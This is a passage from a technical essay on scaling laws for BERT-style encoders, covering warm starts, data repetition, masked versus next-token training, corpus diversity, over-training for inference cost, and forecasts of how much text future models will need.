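Einarsson designed the study mainly to test warm starts, in which training begins from the weights of an existing encoder. Each Icelandic model has the same shape as one in an English family called Ettin, so a warm start changes only the initial weights. Einarsson set each Icelandic token's initial embedding to the average of the English embeddings for the pieces that the English tokenizer would split it into.

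A warm-started model with 136 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, was not significantly worse on any of the four tasks than a model of the same size trained from scratch on 160 tokens per parameter. It used an eighth as much Icelandic text, though it still scored about 4 points lower on acceptability.

Warm starts also changed the result at equal compute. With warm starts, the 378-million model at 10 tokens per parameter scored about 57.0 on question answering, 94.2 on entities, 71.3 on acceptability and 48.7 on sentence errors, while the 136-million model at 80 scored 56.5, 93.9, 72.3 and 48.4. The larger model's deficit disappears, probably because Ettin had already trained both models on about 2 trillion tokens of English and code. A developer who starts from such a model doesn't have to repeat that training, and so can use a larger model with the same compute.

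The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of warm starts at low budgets. In Einarsson's check with new learning rates, their advantage over training from scratch at 10 tokens per parameter shrank by one or two points but remained significant.

### The Ettin encoders

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin models, a set of encoders and matching decoders in six sizes. They trained every size on 2 trillion tokens except the largest, the billion-parameter models, which they stopped at 667 billion tokens because they ran short of computing time. All the encoders used the same recipe, apart from settings such as learning rate and batch warmup that varied with size.

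| Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter | GLUE average | MNLI | CoLA | QQP | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 2 trillion | 118,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 43.9 | 89.8 | 35.6 |
| 32 million | 2 trillion | 63,000 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 39.7 |
| 68 million | 2 trillion | 29,000 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 64.8 | 91.9 | 43.1 |
| 150 million | 2 trillion | 13,000 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 66.9 | 92.4 | 45.7 |
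| 400 million | 2 trillion | 5,000 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 71.3 | 93.0 | 48.4 |
| 1 billion | 667 billion | 667 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 74.4 | 93.0 | 50.1 |

The retrieval score measures how well an encoder's vectors find relevant documents, after fine-tuning on search queries.

The models in the table with up to 400 million parameters all processed the same number of tokens, so differences in their scores show the effect of size. Each increase in size improved every score. Because these models were trained on far more text than any compute-optimal rule calls for, size was the main limit on their performance.

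The two largest encoders also happened to use similar amounts of compute, about 4.8 × 10^21 operations for the 400-million-parameter model and 4.0 × 10^21 for the billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on a third as many tokens but scored 0.8 points higher on GLUE and 1.7 points higher on retrieval. It also did better on tests of code search and long documents, and the two models tied on QQP. The smaller model had 5,000 training tokens per parameter, well above the range that Dervishi and colleagues recommend.

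Ettin also repeats the RoBERTa result in a more extreme form. In Weller and colleagues' tests, their 68-million-parameter encoder scored 87.2 on GLUE, while BERT-Large, five times its size, scored 85.2. But training it took about 8 × 10^20 operations, several times BERT-Large's compute. Ettin's 150-million-parameter encoder took only 2.2 times as much compute as the 68-million one and scored 1.7 points higher.

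The scores near the top of the table are close together. For each model and task, Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings and reported the highest score. Every size went through the same search, so the search should not favour one size over another by much, but it makes a gap of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

### The Latvian encoders

*Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (Znotins, 2026) describes five encoders, each trained on 100 billion tokens from the same 6.4-billion-word corpus. Three are ModernBERT models of different sizes, and the other two use the RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 designs.

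| Model | Parameters | Question answering | Acceptability | Commonsense | Word sense | Entity tagging | Sentiment | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 59 million | 62.8 | 51.3 | 26.7 | 67.6 | 85.1 | 48.8 | 91.7 |
| ModernBERT | 136 million | 69.0 | 57.1 | 27.4 | 73.8 | 85.1 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| ModernBERT | 377 million | 73.6 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 77.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 92.7 |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 58.1 | 59.0 | 23.6 | 71.4 | 88.7 | 50.7 | 92.7 |
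| DeBERTaV3 | 111 million | 69.2 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 54.2 | 92.9 |

In the commonsense test, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of a given sentence from two options. In the word-sense test, it picks the dictionary meaning that a word has in its context.

Among the ModernBERT models, size clearly helps with question answering, judging linguistic acceptability and distinguishing word senses. It probably helps with commonsense reasoning too, but the largest model's score there varied by 8.5 points between fine-tuning runs. Size makes almost no difference to entity recognition or sentiment analysis.

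The 111-million-parameter DeBERTaV3 model nevertheless beat the 377-million-parameter ModernBERT on everything except question answering. The ModernBERT rows show that size helps when the recipe stays the same, so this result doesn't mean that small encoders are better than large ones given the same text. The smaller model did not necessarily take less compute to train. In Antoun and colleagues' French experiments, a DeBERTaV3-type model took about seven times as much processor time per token as a ModernBERT of the same size, partly because of less optimised software.

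No single recipe is best on every task. The RoBERTa model and the 136-million-parameter ModernBERT were trained on the same tokens and are nearly the same size, but RoBERTa scored 3.6 points higher on entity recognition and 10.9 points lower on question answering.

An encoder with more parameters and a large token budget can still perform worse if other design choices are poor. In *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs*, Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with 51 to 475 million parameters on 362 to 448 billion tokens of Finnish, Swedish, English and smaller amounts of other text. On Finnish question answering, their 143-million-parameter model scored 30.0, while an older Finnish BERT with 125 million parameters scored 56.2. Reunamo and colleagues suspect a setting in how the model encodes word positions, which they had raised well above ModernBERT's value to help with long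 texts. The higher value may have made neighbouring positions hard to tell apart, which would hurt tasks that depend on individual tokens.

### Which tasks respond to size

Whether a larger encoder looks worthwhile depends heavily on the test. In part-of-speech tagging, models already score near the highest level the test allows. Accuracy in Icelandic was 97.4% at 136 million parameters and 98.0% at a billion, and accuracy in Latvian rose from 98.7% with the smallest ModernBERT to 98.9% with the largest. Scores differ only slightly more between encoders in dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words.

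The gains on English tests also varied by task. Between 150 million and a billion parameters, Ettin's score rose by 0.6 points on QQP and 1.3 on SST-2, but by 7.5 on CoLA and 5.4 on RTE. Its retrieval score rose by 4.4 points and showed no sign of levelling off. A developer building a search engine therefore has more to gain from a larger encoder than one who needs to detect duplicate questions.

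A small gain near the ceiling can still be useful. The score for Icelandic entity tagging rose from 93.3 at 136 million parameters to 95.1 at a billion, which closes about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. But the effect of either size or data would be hard to detect in an experiment that relied on tests with scores this high.

Some tests are too hard for small encoders. In Icelandic WinoGrande, a model must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to, so guessing gets half the answers right. Einarsson's encoders of up to 378 million parameters scored between 49% and 52% when trained from scratch, and doubling the number of tokens they processed made no clear difference. The billion-parameter encoder reached 59.2%. It had also processed more tokens than the smaller ones, but IceBERT scored only 53.8% after processing far more than any of them, about 215 billion.

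## Repeated and varied text when data is limited

The Icelandic corpus has only 9 billion tokens, so Einarsson's longest runs made seven to nine passes over it. Many languages and specialist fields have much less text. When unique text (U) is the limit, training for longer means repeating the corpus, and the compute formula becomes C ≈ 6 × N × U × passes. A developer can then use the compute budget for either a larger model or more passes, and the better choice depends on how much a model still learns from repeated text.

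### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 decoders on subsets of the web corpus C4, some for as many as 1,500 passes. Their formula is now mainly of historical interest and describes only next-token models, but later work on repeated text still starts from it. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives an effective amount of data:

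D′ = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

r is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes, and 15.4 is a fitted constant. With this constant, each pass counts for about 6% less than the previous one. D′ replaces D in Chinchilla's loss formula. For a decoder trained on a corpus the size of BERT's, 3.9 billion tokens, the formula gives these values.

| Passes | Processed tokens | Effective tokens |
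|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 4 | 16 billion | 14.5 billion |
| 16 | 62 billion | 41 billion |
| 34 | 133 billion | 57 billion |
| 107 | 417 billion | 64 billion |

Four passes over a corpus are predicted to be nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, but no number of passes would be better than one pass over 16.4 times as much. Measurements support the prediction for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

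Muennighoff and colleagues treated surplus parameters in the same way and found that they lose value faster than repeated text, with a constant of 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for text. They therefore advised increasing both the number of passes over the data and the size of the model, with passes increasing slightly faster. At 9.3 × 10^21 operations and 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule recommends reached a lower loss than one that followed the rule.

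The formula cannot represent harmful repetition, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit. These runs were common in Chai and Xiong's 2026 experiments, where about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-pass counterpart ended with a higher loss than that single pass. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text instead of fitting a formula. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

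Larger models also tolerate fewer passes over the same corpus. With a billion unique tokens, the loss reached its minimum after 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion. Encoders are usually small and train on many tokens per parameter, so they should tolerate more repetition than most decoders.

According to Chai and Xiong's fit, extra compute should be split about equally between model size and passes over the data until the predicted loss reaches its minimum. For 500 million unique tokens, that minimum is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, beyond which a larger model or more passes would increase the loss. However, they trained without weight decay or dropout, both of which reduce overfitting.

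### Masked and next-token models on the same text

Masked training seemed to change these limits greatly. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes over the data, and the best masked model reached 3.55 after 500. Fitting Muennighoff's formula gave a constant of about 31 for next-token training and about 500 for masked training.

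Both groups used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested whether the next-token models had needed more weight decay. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens of web text, first with the usual weight decay and then with values many times higher. For the next-token models, they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data together, and the best weight decay was between 0.4 and 3.2.

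| Training | Weight decay | Loss, 140 million parameters | Loss, 257 million | Loss, 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Usual | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked | Usual | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token | Strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked | Strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, masked training performs better than next-token training at every size. Strong weight decay improves both methods and removes masked training's advantage. The small lead of the next-token models in the last two rows is not meaningful, because the loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true value. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay only for the next-token models and used the same setting for the masked ones.

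Masked training tolerates more passes over the same text than next-token training. With the usual weight decay, the masked models reached their lowest loss after 789, 483 and 141 passes, from the smallest to the largest, while the next-token models did best with 16, 8 and 32. But once both had strong weight decay, the masked models did not learn more from the text despite the extra passes. They also used much more compute, since the next-token models needed only 16 to 32 passes for their results.

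These masked models hide half the tokens on average, so the pass counts do not transfer directly to encoders that hide 15%.

### When unique text matters more than size

Xu and colleagues also fitted a law, which they call SoftQ, to 20 next-token results. These covered models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and corpora of 100 to 400 million tokens:

L(N, U) = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.80 + 92.4/U^0.70)^0.179

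N and U are in billions. The law leaves out the number of passes because it predicts the best loss a developer can reach by tuning that number, with no limit on compute. The outer exponent makes size and text reinforce each other, as in the coupled formulas for abundant data. Xu and colleagues fitted the law without the 400-million-token results and then used it to predict them. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.033 for Muennighoff's.

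The law gives a direct answer to whether data or size matters more when text is this scarce.

| Parameters | Predicted loss, 100 million unique tokens | Predicted loss, 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| 664 million | 3.36 | 2.95 |

Quadrupling the amount of unique text lowers the loss by 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger one. Making the model almost five times larger lowers the loss by only 0.13 with the smaller amount of text and 0.23 with the larger amount, so unique text clearly matters more here.

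The relative benefit of more text and more parameters changes quickly as the corpus grows. For a model with 125 million parameters, the size of RoBERTa-Base, the law implies that 1% more text and 1% more parameters help equally at about 260 million unique tokens. BERT's corpus is 15 times larger. The break-even point may differ for a masked encoder, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that BERT and RoBERTa were not short of unique text by this measure.

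### Why new masks could make old text useful

Dynamic masking gives the model a new prediction task each time it sees a sentence, whereas a next-token model repeats the same predictions. At 15% masking, each token is masked 1.5 times on average over ten passes, but about 20% of tokens (0.85^10) are never masked, so the model may predict them for the first time on the eleventh pass. RoBERTa-Large made about 107 passes over its small corpus and so predicted each token around 16 times, with different nearby tokens masked each time.

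Xu and colleagues express this idea mathematically in a toy model. Each training example has a part that identifies it, such as an unusual name, and a part whose patterns recur in other texts. A large enough model can fit a small corpus using only the identifying parts, which are useless on new text. Masking sometimes hides the identifying part, so the model then has to use the recurring patterns.

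Several experiments fit the explanation. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained next-token models on the same text in several shuffled orders, and with 16 orders the loss came close to that of masked training. Chai and Xiong varied the way the tokenizer split words on each pass, which raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four passes but lowered it by 0.154 at 16. Xu and colleagues added a second loss to next-token training, computed on a copy of the text with up to half of the tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

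The same results also show that weight decay can prevent memorisation better than masking. For the model with 257 million parameters, strong weight decay lowered the next-token loss from 3.88 to 3.42, and adding masking lowered it only slightly further, to 3.40. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that next-token models with dropout and weight decay can match or beat diffusion models on repeated text, and attributes the diffusion models' efficiency mainly to randomly masking input tokens. Masked models can also overfit, as Cheng and colleagues saw with a 3-billion-parameter protein encoder. Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing new masks at BERT's training length, perhaps because BERT's ten prepared copies of each sequence already supplied enough variety.

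Masked language modeling predicts only a few of the tokens in each pass, which is a disadvantage when the corpus is so large that one pass is enough. In experiments with 100 billion training tokens, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-token training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone.

### How much unique text an encoder needs

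Loss on held-out text does not show which abilities an encoder trained on a small corpus lacks. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books, with three models at each size. It also included the published RoBERTa-Base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

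The models were tested in four ways. Two of the tests used a small classifier to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' frozen vectors. One measured the classifier's accuracy, and the other measured how compactly it could encode the answers. The third test, BLiMP, checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differed by a single edit. The fourth was fine-tuning on five SuperGLUE tasks.

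| Ability | Unique words needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement, such as between subject and verb | Nearly all gains between 1 and 10 million |
| Syntactic information in frozen vectors | 90% of gains by about 10 million |
| Long-distance links, as in questions | 90% of gains between 1 and 100 million |
| Semantic information in frozen vectors | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Commonsense resolution of pronouns | Large gains only between 1 and 30 billion |
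| SuperGLUE tasks after fine-tuning | Fastest gains mostly above 1 billion, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

With 100 million words, the models were within 9 points of human accuracy on BLiMP, and training on more text added only 6 points. Even RoBERTa-Base did not learn some distinctions involving quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least".

The thresholds up to a billion words are better supported than those above it, because the 30-billion-word results come from a different model, RoBERTa-Base, which was trained on news and web pages with its own training settings. RoBERTa-Base processed 2.1 trillion tokens, so longer training may explain part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues expected SuperGLUE scores to keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text. However, when Liu and colleagues used ten times more text with the same number of updates, RoBERTa-Large's GLUE average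 barely changed.

### A small varied corpus against a large one

In February 2026, Estève, Servan and colleagues tested whether variety could replace quantity in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*. They drew a random base of 105 million words from a 2.4-billion-word pool of French Wikipedia and a public collection of translated texts, then enlarged it in two ways. One method added random sentences. The other compared candidate sentences in groups and kept the sentence from each group that most increased the entropy of the vocabulary, a measure that rises as a corpus spreads its words more evenly over more word types.

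They trained a ModernBERT with 200 million parameters on each corpus. Training took 1,775 hours on H100 processors for the full corpus and 483 hours for each smaller one. The table gives scores after fine-tuning on entailment, paraphrase and MEDIA, a French dialogue test in which the model assigns one of 152 labels to each word. The last two columns instead give scores for frozen encoders on MEDIA and MultiATIS++, another labelling test with 131 labels.

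| Corpus (words) | Hours | Entailment | Paraphrase | MEDIA | MEDIA, frozen | MultiATIS++, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 2.4 billion | 1,775 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 83.2 |
| Random, 400 million | 483 | 75.1 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 60.3 | 84.0 |
| Varied, 400 million | 483 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 84.5 |
| Random, 240 million | 483 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 59.7 | 84.4 |
| Varied, 230 million | 483 | 74.9 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
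| Random, 150 million | 483 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 82.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
| Varied, 150 million | 483 | 75.0 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 61.5 | 84.3 |
| Base only, 105 million | 483 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 78.0 | 50.4 | 77.8 |

After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on the full corpus did not score best on any of Estève and colleagues' six tests, despite using 3.7 times the compute. Models pretrained on random and varied selections did about equally well. Most differences are within the spread of the five fine-tuning runs, and only one model was pretrained on each corpus.

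Variety helped only with frozen encoders and small corpora. On MEDIA, the varied selection beat the random one by 9.6 points at 150 million words and by 2 at about 230 million, but trailed it by 1.2 at 400 million. Estève and colleagues show frozen scores only for the two tasks with marked gains, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Scores with the random corpora rose sharply between 150 and 240 million words and then levelled off, not far above the point where Zhang and colleagues saw most linguistic information saturate.

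The small corpora must have been repeated many times. The original English ModernBERT took 1,879 H100 hours to process 2 trillion tokens. At that speed, 483 hours would cover about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 4,000 passes over the smallest corpus. Even if the true number is several times lower, the fine-tuned scores held up well under heavy repetition.

The French scores may have held up because the tests have plenty of labelled data. The French entailment test has 393,000 training examples, while RTE, one of the SuperGLUE tasks that needed billions of words of pretraining text, has about 2,500. A model can learn much of what it missed in pretraining by fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples, but hardly from a few thousand.

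The full corpus was also a weak baseline. Antoun and colleagues' French ModernBERT, trained on a far larger corpus, scored six to seven points above the best model in the table on both entailment and paraphrase. The training recipes differ, so the larger corpus may not be the cause, but 150 million varied words have not been shown to replace a corpus of that size.

The studies therefore support different meanings of "more data". For abilities that need billions of words, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that more unique text helps, though their largest model also had more training. The repetition experiments suggest that processing more tokens by repeating text helps only until the model starts to overfit, and that point depends heavily on weight decay. The French results suggest that more varied text helps frozen encoders trained on less than about 240 million words, but provide no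 evidence that it helps after fine-tuning.

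## Training past the optimum, and what it does to forecasts

According to *moBERTo* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), the smaller version of ModernBERT has 149 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. That is about 13,400 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under Chinchilla's rule and roughly 90 under Dervishi and colleagues' law for masked training. By either standard, its developers trained it far past the optimum. But a compute-optimal ratio minimises only training compute, and a widely used encoder may use far more compute after training than during it.

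### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the later cost into the optimisation. A developer who wants a particular loss, and expects the finished model to process T tokens in use, should choose the N and D that reach that loss with the smallest total

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T.

The first part is training compute, and the second is the compute for running the model, at 2 operations per parameter per token. A smaller model takes less compute to run, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same loss, which raises training compute.

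Chinchilla's formula turns this into a simple condition. Without the cost of use, the best split satisfies βB/D^β = αA/N^α. With it, the condition becomes

βB/D^β = s × αA/N^α,

where s is training's share of the total compute. If training is half the total, the developer should keep adding tokens until another 1% of them lowers the loss only half as much as another 1% of parameters would.

The ratio rises steeply as s falls. Epoch AI's refit of Chinchilla has nearly equal exponents, so I set both to 0.36 and start from an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter.

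| Training's share of total compute | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 140 |
| 20% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 12,000 |

These numbers depend heavily on the exponent, and those at the bottom of the table are rough. Sardana and colleagues did test the extreme range, though, by training 47 decoders at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that loss still followed the scaling law. They concluded that anyone expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests.

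### What over-training costs

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured the penalty. They trained 104 decoders, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web and mixed corpora at ratios from 5 to 640. For each ratio they plotted the loss above its floor against compute, on logarithmic axes. The lines came out parallel, so over-training raises the loss at a given budget without changing how fast the loss falls as the budget grows. Their law is

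L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η,

where M is tokens per parameter and a, b and η are fitted. It is Chinchilla's formula rewritten, with both exponents set equal to 2η. The first term in the brackets grows as the model gets too small for its tokens, and the second grows as it gets too large.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the law to small training runs that used about 2.4 × 10^19 operations in total. They then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute.

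The same law gives the extra training a smaller model needs to match a larger model's loss. The table compares decoders that all reach the same loss, again with exponents of 0.36 and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 640 | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| 13,400 | 24 | 0.19 |

At first, 20% more training compute gives a model little more than half the size, and each later use takes little more than half the compute. Going from 640 to 13,400 tokens per parameter takes almost nine times the training compute and removes only a third of the remaining parameters. A model smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size cannot reach the target loss however much text it trains on, because at that size the loss due to limited size alone equals the whole gap between the target loss and the floor.

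### Current practice

Recent decoders are trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. According to Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025), the 27-billion-parameter version was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion version on 2 trillion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) was trained on 15.5 trillion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active for any one token.

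Among encoders, Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *NorBERTo*, trained two sizes of a Portuguese ModernBERT on a single pass over 226 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, active parameters | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| Gemma 3, large | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Gemma 3, small | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
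| NorBERTo-large | 395 million | 226 billion | 570 |
| NorBERTo-base | 150 million | 226 billion | 1,500 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | 2 trillion | 13,400 |
| Ettin, smallest encoder | 17 million | 2 trillion | 118,000 |

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Chinchilla recommends. Counting only the active parameters, which determine the compute, the ratio is 480.

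The ratios also depend on the tokenizer. Silva and colleagues' corpus contains 331 billion tokens when split with GPT-2's vocabulary and 226 billion with a vocabulary learned from the corpus itself. With the GPT-2 count, NorBERTo-base would have a ratio of 2,200 tokens per parameter.

Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters partly because developers often train every size in a family on the same text. The ratio then rises as the model shrinks, so a 17-million-parameter encoder can reach 118,000 tokens per parameter without anyone having calculated that this ratio was right.

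### When 13,400 tokens per parameter makes sense

ModernBERT-base took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations to train. According to the over-training law, an encoder of about 670 million parameters could have reached the same loss after 60 billion tokens, assuming the optimum for masked training is 90 tokens per parameter. Training it would have taken 2.4 × 10^20 operations, about a seventh as many.

The larger encoder would then need about 1.0 × 10^9 more operations for every token it processed in use. After 1.5 trillion tokens, or 3 billion documents of 500 tokens, the small encoder has saved as much computation as its extra training took. A search company can process that many tokens for one large index, and the users of a public checkpoint can reach that total together even if none of them comes close alone.

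A ratio that breaks even with the training optimum is not necessarily the best one. An encoder trained on, say, 3,000 tokens per parameter would capture most of the saving with much less training. By Sardana and colleagues' condition, 13,400 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if training takes about 17% of all the compute the model ever uses, which means processing roughly 60 billion documents. That seems high for most encoders, though not for a widely used one.

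The calculation applies a law fitted to decoders to encoders, and it treats models with the same pretraining loss as equal, though users care about scores after fine-tuning. I'd trust its order of magnitude but not much more. It also leaves out reasons to prefer a small model other than total operations. A search query needs an answer in milliseconds, and a small encoder fits on cheap hardware. Laitz and colleagues say companies still use encoders for retrieval and classification because they balance performance, delay and cost.

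A developer may not have enough data to match ModernBERT's ratio of 13,400 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, NorBERTo-large would have to process 5.3 trillion tokens, or 23 passes over what Silva and colleagues describe as the largest open Portuguese corpus.

### Whether over-trained models are harder to fine-tune

The laws above predict pretraining loss, and Gadre and colleagues extended theirs to test scores. Average error on 17 tasks fell smoothly as loss fell, and they predicted the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, although individual tasks were harder to predict. But they tested the models straight after pretraining, whereas encoders almost always get further training before use.

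Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where extra pretraining made a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open decoder with about a billion parameters, and tuned each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that any change to its weights, including those from fine-tuning, does more damage.

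The decline began between roughly 2,000 and 3,000 tokens per parameter, and ModernBERT and most of the Ettin encoders were trained well past that range. If encoders decline in the same way, a developer could be paying for extra tokens that lower the final score.

Springer and colleagues experimented on decoders, and the closest evidence for encoders suggests the opposite. RoBERTa-Large's fine-tuned results were still improving with more pretraining at 5,900 tokens per parameter. However, its training and tasks were quite different from instruction tuning, and 5,900 is less than half of ModernBERT's ratio.

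Laitz and colleagues' Portuguese encoder provides an indirect check at the higher ratio. They trained the finished ModernBERT-base on another 60 billion tokens, five passes over 12 billion tokens of Portuguese, using about 3% of the original compute. Its average score on three Portuguese search tests rose from 0.386 to 0.500, and its score on a Portuguese version of GLUE from 0.642 to 0.685. The same architecture trained from random weights on the same text did much worse.

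So the weights could still adapt to a new language after 2 trillion tokens, but the English GLUE score fell from 0.830 to 0.771. Neither result shows whether a ModernBERT stopped at 500 billion tokens would have adapted better. Testing that would mean fine-tuning several checkpoints of one encoder, each with its own learning rate, which would take little compute for anyone who has kept the checkpoints.

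### How much text future models will need

The choice between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's exponents matters much more for forecasts of text demand than for any single encoder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the tokens needed grow about 1.5-fold a year under Kaplan's rule, where tokens grow as C^0.27, and 2-fold under Chinchilla's. After five years, the increases are 7-fold and 34-fold.

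The table gives the processed tokens for three budgets. Its last column uses 500 tokens per parameter, close to the ratios for Kimi K2 and the larger Gemma.

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's ratio of 20 | Over-trained, ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.14 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 10^26 | 0.48 trillion | 18 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 10^28 | 1.7 trillion | 180 trillion | 910 trillion |

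Epoch AI's main estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text, from *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projects that, if trends continue, developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

A single training run would process 300 trillion tokens at about 3 × 10^28 operations with 20 tokens per parameter, and at about 10^27 with 500. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, over-training brings the date of such a run forward by a little over two years. Under Kaplan's rule, a run would need about 10^36 operations to use that much text, so a forecaster who believed the 2020 exponent would have had no reason to worry about running out of text for decades. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail long before that scale.

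The shortage arrives later if developers repeat text, generate it, or buy text that isn't public. The forecast also depends on the accuracy of its compute figures. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, tokens grow as the square root of compute, so a fourfold overestimate of a model's training compute leads to a twofold overestimate of its tokens.

### What the change of allocation saved

A better allocation also counts as algorithmic progress, because it reaches the same loss with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, estimates the saving. Assuming Chinchilla's loss formula is true, it calculates the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, then the compute a model sized by Chinchilla's rule would need to match it. For 2023 budgets, which it puts at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the saving is 3.7-fold.

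The calculation uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, but Epoch AI later found errors in the fit behind them. The corrected constants give a smaller saving.

| Training compute | Saving, printed constants | Saving, Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^19 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 8 |

The saving from switching away from Kaplan's rule almost disappears at an encoder's budget, but it is large at 10^24 operations if anyone was following the rule at that scale. According to the study, nobody knows which rule many developers used, so its figure is an upper estimate of the actual saving.

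The study estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which the reallocation contributed 3.7-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by logarithms, which gives the reallocation about 16% of the total. With the refit, its share would be about 11%. The change from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers accounts for 72%, or 352-fold. The remaining improvements, such as better optimisers, activation functions and mixture-of-experts designs, together come to about 2.6-fold.

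The total is much less certain than those shares. Changing the measured gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curve still passing through a measured point.

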